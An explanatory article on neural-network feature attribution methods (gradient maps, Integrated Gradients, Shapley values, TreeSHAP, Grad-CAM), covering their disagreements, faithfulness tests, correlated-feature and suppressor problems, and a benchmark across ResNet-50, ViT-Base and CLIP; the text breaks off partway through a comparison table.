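# Choosing explanation methods by network architecture and field of use, to explain predictions or to support scientific discovery

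## What an attribution is and what people want from it

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each input feature contributed to one output of a model. A feature is whatever unit receives a score, such as a pixel, a column of a table, a DNA base or an atom in a molecule. The model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that training tunes until the outputs match known examples. Nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading millions of weights, so people in medicine, finance, law and science use attributions to get some idea of what the prediction was based on. Some scientists also train a network on data about a climate or a genome, then look in its attributions for hints about the climate or genome itself.

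A model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number, such as the score for the class "tumour". An attribution is a vector $\phi(f, x) = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$. This definition doesn't specify what it means for a feature $x_i$ to contribute to the output, so each method defines it in its own way. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that every attribution method makes assumptions and that an attribution score has meaning only relative to them.

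### The main methods

The simplest method is the gradient map, or saliency map, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output would change if feature $i$ changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every feature. Input times gradient multiplies this slope by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the products $w_i x_i$ are the terms of the sum. For a curved function, each product extrapolates the local slope back to $x_i = 0$, which may be badly wrong.

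Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, does not rely on the slope at one point. It needs a baseline $x'$, the reference input against which the method compares the prediction, such as a black image. It then adds up the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

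These scores sum to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness that follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It resets a feature (or a patch of pixels) to its baseline value and records the drop in the output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule for what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features:

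$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The weights are what comes out of adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging. An exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, so software samples subsets instead once $d$ passes about 20. The simplest value function puts absent features at their baseline values; there are others, and they part ways when features are correlated.

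Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns and store the results in a stack of small grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each showing where one pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such stack, weights each grid by the average gradient of the output with respect to it, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\text{map} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big), \qquad a_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

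Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, and $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. ReLU is also the most common building block of the networks. The result is a coarse map of regions, which software enlarges to the size of the image. Finally, relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward through the network layer by layer, using rules that preserve the total.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs,

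$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2),$$

at the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used this network to illustrate saturation. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x_1 + x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however large the inputs become.

At $(1, 1)$ the quantity inside the ReLU is $-1$, so the function is flat there and both the gradient and input times gradient are $(0, 0)$. Occlusion resets $x_1$ to 0, which gives $f(0, 1) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(0) = 1$, the same output as before, and the same holds for $x_2$. All three methods therefore assign zero to both inputs, even though the network outputs 1.

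Integrated Gradients follows the straight path through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope in each feature is 1 while $2\alpha < 1$ and 0 afterwards, so the integral is ½ for each. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second changes nothing, so its average is ½. The average for $x_2$ is also ½.

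| Method | Scores | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (0, 0) | effect of a small change in one feature |
| Input times gradient | (0, 0) | that slope, scaled by the feature's value |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | effect of resetting one feature while the other stays |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | share of the rise from 0 to 1 along the straight path |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | average effect of adding the feature, over both orders |

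All of these are calculated correctly. Suppose the output is a loan refusal and the two inputs are blemishes on the applicant's record, either of which is enough for a refusal. If the applicant asks whether clearing up one blemish would help, the answer is no, so zero is the right score. But if the applicant asks why the result differs from that of someone with a clean record, the answer should include both blemishes.

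Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Since $x_1$ is smaller all along the straight path from the baseline to the input, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to it, giving $(1, 0)$. Shapley values are $(½, ½)$, because neither feature raises the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

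The baseline matters as much as the formula. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey compute Integrated Gradients scores of $(½, ½)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$. The second baseline has the same $x_1$ as the input, so $x_1$ scores zero. In images, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ likewise gives every black pixel a score of zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA they used either the background frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence, because an all-zero input does not correspond to any DNA sequence.

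### How far methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree outside toy examples. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods gave different top features, ordered them differently, or gave them different signs. Differences in the raw numbers did not bother them, since 24 of the 25 thought those were not comparable across methods.

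The team then compared six methods on four datasets: gradient maps, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input), KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs on perturbed copies of the input and reports its coefficients). One model was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On a news text classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words. On images, agreement varied greatly with the unit of scoring. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the picture, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single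 pixels.

In the COMPAS results, gradient maps agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but pairs across these two groups disagreed. The toy network helps explain why, since the first group measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably harmless, because the methods correctly measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. That seems too strong. On a linear model with a zero baseline, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values (with absent features at the baseline) all coincide, so when they differ on an input, the user learns that the model is not linear there. In the worked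 example, a user would notice the saturation from the gap between 0 and ½.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how a method removes features and how it divides up the joint effects of several features. It also looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on flood detection from radar images, finds that even a single method's results vary with its settings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can still have different attributions. This last result is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to learn about the world from one trained network. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective. This produces a different model, whose explanations conflict less but are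 not necessarily right.

Practitioners have mostly had to improvise when explanations disagree. In a second part of their study, Krishna and colleagues asked people who had met such disagreement at work how they resolved it. Of 14 respondents, seven had a personal rule of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

### Testing an explanation

The two respondents who wanted a measurement were asking for faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model computes. The usual test perturbs features and checks whether the output moves as the scores predict. One version, infidelity, is the expected squared error

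$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

over random perturbations $I$, where lower is better. Unfortunately the choice of perturbation brings the old ambiguity back. If the test resets one feature at a time in the worked example, the scores $(0, 0)$ have an error of 0 and $(½, ½)$ an error of ¼. If it resets both together, $(½, ½)$ has an error of 0 and $(0, 0)$ an error of 1. There is a second difficulty. Removing features often creates an off-manifold input, an artificial input unlike any in the training data, and the output may drop merely because the network has never seen anything like it.

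Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Some papers measure it as "sensitivity", the largest change in the attribution scores within a small distance of the input, where lower is better. Localisation is how much the high scores fall within a region that a person has marked, such as the box around an object. It is easy to measure but can be misleading. If a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, a faithful map will highlight the leaf and get a lower localisation score.

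Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate a bad method from a bad model or from artefacts of the perturbed data, so they argued from axioms. One axiom requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions; another is completeness. They presented Integrated Gradients as the only path method that also treats symmetric features alike. Others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives four new sets of conditions, each satisfied only by Integrated Gradients. The method therefore hardly seems arbitrary, but the case for it still depends on whether a user wants those axioms to hold.

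*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) set a more modest requirement, that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. The first test replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights became random. Its combination with Grad-CAM failed too. The maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no model. Integrated Gradients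 gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were random, but the correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop for Integrated Gradients, and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to the randomisation.

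Two later papers make it hard to defend choosing methods by this test, as many people did. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that the original images mostly show one centred object, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to the same place. They built tasks with a reference explanation, a correct answer known from how they made the data. In one task, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the untrained ones.

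Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test's usual similarity measure gives pure noise an excellent result, because the measure depends on the covariance between two maps and noise maps have none. The test also randomises the network from the top down, so the early layers stay intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, random layers above them cannot make the lake matter, and a faithful map should stay partly the same. On an occlusion test of faithfulness, Guided Backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat gradient maps and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order on the randomisation test. None of these critics disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model. The randomisation test can still expose a method that ignores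 the model altogether, provided the task gives the two networks something different to respond to, but it is not a sound way to rank the other methods.

### Three purposes

People want attributions for at least three purposes, all of which Sundararajan and colleagues mention: to debug a network, to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and to extract insights from what a network has learned. The first is an audit of a prediction, to find out what the model did, whether or not it was sensible. In the second, a clinician or lender must make a decision about one person and needs to know whether to follow the model. In the third, a scientist uses the model only to learn about the phenomenon behind the data.

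The best method may well differ between them. An auditor needs faithfulness above all, so a map that highlights a hospital's stamp in the corner of an X-ray is a success if the network did use the stamp. A clinician has little use for a map that changes completely between two nearly identical scans. A rejected borrower may need to know the effect of changing one item, which occlusion measures, more than a fair division of credit. The scientist needs more than even a perfectly faithful attribution, because it also matters how well the model's predictions match the outcomes of the real system (its reliability) and whether another equally accurate model would have relied on the same features. The attribution gives the scientist a candidate hypothesis about the phenomenon, which still has to be tested against the world.

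## Two Shapley values for one prediction when variables are correlated

Most software for Shapley values handles absent features by averaging over the data rather than setting them to a fixed baseline, and there are two ways to average. Both give the same scores when the features are independent, but they can give quite different scores for the same prediction when features are correlated, as they are in nearly all real data.

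### Two ways to leave a feature out

Let $x_S$ be the values of the features in the set $S$, and let $X_{\bar S}$ be the absent features, treated as random. The interventional value function holds $x_S$ fixed and draws the absent features from the data as a whole:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match $x_S$:

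$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Suppose a model predicts a mansion's price from its floor area and number of bedrooms. When the number of bedrooms is treated as unknown, the interventional calculation keeps the mansion's floor area and averages the model's predictions over the bedroom counts of all homes, including one-bedroom flats. The conditional calculation averages only over the bedroom counts of other mansions. If floor area and number of bedrooms were independent, mansions would have the same distribution of bedroom counts as other homes, and the two averages would be equal.

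The smallest example has a model that ignores one of its inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Let both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.8, and take the input $(1, 1)$. For such features $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = x_2] = 0.8\,x_2$, which gives these values:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | $\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$ | $\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$ |
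| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | $\mathbb{E}[X_1] = 0$ | $\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 1] = 0.8$ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is present alone. Averaged over the two orders of adding the features, the interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0,$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0.8 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.4.$$

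Both pairs sum to 1, the difference between this prediction and the average one. The interventional value of $x_2$ is 0 because changing $x_2$ would not change the output. Its conditional value is positive because knowing only that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. Interventional values are true to the model because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional values are true to the data because they follow the correlations among features.

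Their first application was lending. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub, then ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They set up to ten features to their means, in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional value $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the output drops when feature $i$ is set to its mean. The experiment is therefore more an illustration than a test, but it remains true that an applicant who wants a different answer from this lender gains nothing by changing a feature its model ignores.

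In the second application, a search for genes, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the list than the interventional ranking did. When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Interventional values are zero for the dropped genes, while conditional values spread credit over the whole group, so a true gene that the Lasso dropped can still rank highly.

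Changing the model also worked. An Elastic Net, a regression whose penalty keeps correlated features together, recovered the genes with interventional values about as well as the Lasso did with conditional ones. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation for the Lasso took six hours. A shortlist of correlated genes should not depend on which one a sparse model happened to keep. Either remedy helps with that, so the experiment doesn't show that scientists need conditional values. Both remedies also give credit to genes that are only correlated with a causal one, which is acceptable if the list is used to choose genes to test, but not if it is reported as findings.

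### Unused features and unrealistic inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already objected to any use of conditional values. In their example, the model is again $f = x_1$, but the two features are binary and always equal. The conditional value of $x_2$ is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is never zero, although the model ignores $x_2$.

Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world. To find the effect of one input, one should therefore set it and draw the others from their usual distribution, regardless of the value set. The interventional value function does this. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP software in 2017, had defined their scores with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues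 concluded that the approximation was the right quantity and that attempts to "improve" it were a mistake.

Chen and colleagues found the same behaviour in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index received a conditional score although it was not an input to the model. They considered this useful because the score could reveal that a lender's model tracks a protected attribute through other features, even when the attribute is left out.

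*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional values by arguing that interventional ones rely on off-manifold inputs. The interventional calculation keeps some features of the case being explained and takes the rest from another case. Combining two handwritten digits this way produces an image that does not look like a digit. Training does little to constrain a network's output for such inputs.

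In one demonstration, they trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, yet its interventional score for sex dropped to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. In the other demonstration, they built 10,000 synthetic cases with 20 features each, where 1% were outliers because their first five features contradicted the rest. A detector found every outlier. The interventional values failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of the explanations when the data had almost no noise, and in two thirds when it had more. Conditional values made far fewer errors. The interventional errors arose because splicing combined features that contradicted each other, which created new outliers.

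The two sides disagree about whether an explanation should distinguish two models that behave alike on every realistic input. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and have mean 0, the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ make identical predictions. Their interventional values at $(1, 1)$ are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while the conditional values are $(½, ½)$ for both. The difference between the models matters when one input can change without the other, as when a sensor fails or a borrower closes one account, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the predictions correlate with. An auditor checking for discrimination probably needs both values. If sex has an interventional value of zero but a large conditional value, that is a sign that the predictions depend on sex through other features, which may or may not be legitimate grounds for the decision.

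Conditional values are also hard to compute because the conditional distribution is usually unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes. Users have to estimate it for many sets of features with a second model, and errors in that model affect the explanation. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), two current software packages for conditional importance provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites both the extra modelling needed for conditional values and the unrealistic inputs used for the other kind as reasons to doubt the whole Shapley-based approach to feature importance.

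### Exact values for tree ensembles

A decision tree passes an input through a series of yes-or-no splits, each on one feature, until the input reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. Random forests and gradient-boosted models combine many such trees and are very common for tabular data. For these models, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly and quickly, while other models usually need sampling.

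TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for either of two value functions. The interventional version needs a set of background cases, while the path-dependent version needs only the tree. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the path-dependent version follows the splits on present features and, at a split on an absent feature, averages the branches, weighted by how many training cases went down each.

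This sounds like a conditional expectation but generally isn't one. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, constructed two trees that make identical predictions. Each feature is either low or high. The prediction is 10 when both are low or both are high, and −5 otherwise. In the data, 20% of cases are low on both, 60% are high on both, and 10% fall in each mixed group. Tree A splits on $x_1$ first and tree B on $x_2$ first. For a case that is low on both, the values are:

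| Features present | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $x_1$ | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | **4.25** | **−1.25** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

In tree A, knowing $x_1$ sends the case down the low branch, where two thirds of the training cases are also low on $x_2$, so the average is $\tfrac23 \cdot 10 - \tfrac13 \cdot 5 = 5$, which is the conditional value. If only $x_2$ is known, the path-dependent method averages over the first split, where 30% of all cases go left, and gets $0.3 \cdot 10 - 0.7 \cdot 5 = -0.5$, which is the interventional value. The path-dependent score therefore mixes the two value functions according to the order of the splits, and here it has the wrong size in both trees and the wrong sign in one.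 Liu and colleagues prove that more data would not help.

The discrepancy can be large. In one analysis of California house prices, the path-dependent calculation put the average main effect of latitude 43% below the interventional one. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, point out that US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent scores, two lenders whose models compute the same function could give the same applicant different reasons. Recent releases of TreeSHAP use the interventional version by default, which removes this problem, but users still have to decide whether they want interventional values.

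### Suppressor variables

So far, a feature has received credit because it was correlated with something the model used. The opposite also happens: a model may rely on a feature that carries no information about the target by itself. Suppose an instrument measures a signal $z$ contaminated by a disturbance $d$, and a second instrument measures only the disturbance:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

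If $z$ and $d$ are independent, $x_2$ alone is useless for predicting $z$. But the model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly, and it needs the weight of −1 on $x_2$ to do so. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

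Conditional values do not remove the suppressor. Let $z$ and $d$ be standard normal, and take $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, so that $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 2$ and the output is 1. The interventional values are simply the terms of the sum, $(3, -2)$. For the conditional ones, $x_1$ alone gives an expected output of 1.5 (half of $x_1$ is signal on average) and $x_2$ alone gives 0, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[(1.5 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1.25, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1.5)\big] = -0.25.$$

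*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature problem and shows that gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and both kinds of Shapley value all assign importance to the suppressor. These attributions pass faithfulness tests that delete features, because the predictions get worse without the suppressor. A few methods, including the covariance between each feature and the model's output, give it exactly zero importance. These methods use the statistics of the data as well as the model.

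The score of −2 correctly describes the model, which uses $x_2$ and will fail if the second instrument breaks. But an auditor would be wrong to infer that the predictions favour cases with low $x_2$, because the output equals $z$, which is independent of $x_2$. If $x_2$ were a protected attribute, deleting it would make matters worse, because the best prediction from $x_1$ alone is $x_1/2 = (z + d)/2$, which varies with $d$.

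A scientist studying $z$ should not report $x_2$ as related to it, and changing $x_2$ in the world would not change $z$. The score might still be a useful lead about the measurement of $x_1$. But the score of −2 alone cannot distinguish a suppressor from a feature that really lowers the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

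Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if the feature by itself is statistically associated with the target. This rules out suppressors, but it is too strict for science. Suppose half the population carries one gene variant, half carries another, and the two are independent. If a disease occurs when exactly one of them is present, neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although both are needed to predict it.

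Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that features have to be judged in combination, and use causal knowledge to do so. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates eaten, so a reading of 130 suggests diabetes if the breakfast was tiny, but a healthy patient if it was huge. Ordinary conditional Shapley values therefore make carbohydrates look protective. Martin and Haufe instead treat glucose as if an intervention had set it, which cuts its link to breakfast and diabetes, and the score for carbohydrates drops to zero. This hypothetical intervention is on the patient, whereas the "interventional" value function of Janzing and colleagues intervenes only on the inputs of a program. Their method requires a diagram of what causes what, which in many fields is what the scientist is trying to find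 out.

### Importance for a scientific question

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) starts by distinguishing several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. The table applies them to $x_2$ in two of the examples above: the suppressor, and the model $f = x_1$ with correlated features, where the outcome is $x_1$ itself.

| $x_2$ is irrelevant if... | Suppressor | Correlated feature |
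|---|---|---|
| the model's output never depends on it | relevant | irrelevant |
| it is independent of the outcome | irrelevant | relevant |
| it adds no information once the other features are known | relevant | irrelevant |
| the best possible predictions are as good without it | relevant | irrelevant |
| changing it in the world does not change the outcome | irrelevant | depends on why the features are correlated |

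Raskutti and colleagues also prove when some of these senses coincide. For instance, association with the outcome and causal effect coincide if an experimenter assigns the feature at random. Experiments that switch off single genes approximate random assignment, but one gene may still affect another only through intermediates, and someone looking for a drug target may need the direct effect.

A Shapley value averages over all sets of other features, so it does not correspond exactly to any one row. In the first example, a feature that adds nothing once $x_1$ is known still got a conditional score of 0.4. *MinShap* (2026) gives another example, a causal chain in which an early link gets a positive Shapley value although the last link makes it redundant. It also shows that the features with the highest Shapley values need not form the best set.

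*xplainfi* (2026), an R software package, distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm across many training samples, and in the process that generated the data. A Shapley value computed on one model describes importance only to that model. To measure importance to the algorithm, the user usually has to refit it on resampled data. A Lasso refitted on other leukaemia patients, for example, might well keep a different gene from the same correlated group.

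## Eleven attribution methods compared on a convolutional network, a vision transformer and CLIP

In medical imaging, most published attributions come from Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, whatever kind of network made the prediction. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested whether one method works well for every network. They ran eleven methods on three image classifiers, ranked them on six scores, and used the ranks to recommend a method for each network and type of image. Few papers give such specific advice, and readers can check it against the scores.

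### The networks, images and scores

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers. Its convolutional layers combine only neighbouring positions, and its skip connections add the input of each block of layers to the block's output. ViT-Base is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and in every layer uses attention to update each vector with information from all the others. Both networks learned to classify images from labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images paired with captions. It has an image encoder (here also a vision transformer) and a text encoder, and its contrastive training made each image's vector similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions.

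Kowsar and colleagues tested the methods on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and on ten datasets from MedMNIST v2, a collection of small medical images. They scored only images that the network had classified correctly.

The eleven methods include gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion and Integrated Gradients (IG). The other five are variants of IG. IG+SmoothGrad averages IG over noisy copies of the image, Guided IG sets its path by the size of the gradients, Blur IG starts from a blurred image instead of a black one, and IG-IDGI discards the part of each gradient that it treats as noise. Random Direction IG follows random paths and serves as a lower bound.

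Two of the six scores, insertion and deletion, measure faithfulness from the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ pixels with the highest attribution scores, $b$ a blank or blurred image, and $p$ the network's confidence in the class. With $d$ pixels in all,

$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p\big(x_{S_k}, b_{\bar S_k}\big), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p\big(b_{S_k}, x_{\bar S_k}\big).$$

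Insertion reveals the top pixels first and deletion removes them first, so a good map should restore confidence quickly and score high on insertion but low on deletion. The third faithfulness score, infidelity, is the squared error of the output changes the map predicts, measured here under Gaussian noise.

Two further scores, PIC and AIC, start from a blurred image and restore regions in order of attribution. PIC measures the network's confidence as a fraction of the original, and AIC measures whether the predicted class is correct. Kowsar and colleagues call these localisation scores, but neither compares a map with a region marked by a person. The last score, sensitivity, measures robustness, and lower is better. Each method is ranked from 1 to 11 on every score, and its result is the average of the six ranks. Random ranking would give each method an expected average of 6.

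### Ranks by imaging domain

SmoothGrad ranks first overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranks 11th overall on ViT-Base and seventh on CLIP, while Grad-CAM ranks fourth on ResNet-50 and second on CLIP. The table gives the best method in each domain with its average rank.

| Domain (number of datasets) | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1) | Grad-CAM, 2.67 | Grad-CAM, 2.17 | SmoothGrad, 2.83 |
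| CT (3) | gradient map and Blur IG, 4.83 | Grad-CAM, 4.00 | Grad-CAM, 4.22 |
| Ophthalmology (2) | SmoothGrad, 2.33 | Grad-CAM, 2.67 | Integrated Gradients, 4.08 |
| Microscopy (3) | gradient map and SmoothGrad, 4.17 | Grad-CAM, 3.06 | occlusion, 4.44 |
| Dermatology (1) | Guided Backpropagation, 4.17 | Guided Backpropagation, 3.83 | occlusion, 2.83 |
| Ultrasound (1) | gradient map, 3.83 | IG+SmoothGrad, 3.67 | occlusion, 4.00 |

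Even within one domain, a method's rank can depend heavily on the network. On CT, Grad-CAM has the worst average rank of the eleven methods on ResNet-50 (7.78) but the best on both transformers. Some of the overall leads are narrow. If every dataset counts equally, Grad-CAM leads by 1.6 ranks on ViT-Base, but SmoothGrad leads by only 0.3 on ResNet-50 and occlusion by 0.4 on CLIP.

A bigger problem is that the average ranks in the main text do not match those in the supplement, where Kowsar and colleagues also list every method's raw scores for each dataset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM has an average rank of 2.67 in the main text and 4.50 in the supplement. The raw scores support the supplement's figure, since they put Grad-CAM first on insertion, PIC and AIC, third on infidelity, tenth on sensitivity and last on deletion, and $(1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 10 + 11)/6 = 4.5$. The overall ranks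 in the main text also run up to 12 on both transformers, although there are only eleven methods.

The top-ranked methods differ between the main text's tables and the supplement's. The next table gives each method's average rank over all eleven datasets, first from the main text and then from the supplement.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4.6 / 5.7 | 6.9 / 6.4 | 6.0 / 7.9 |
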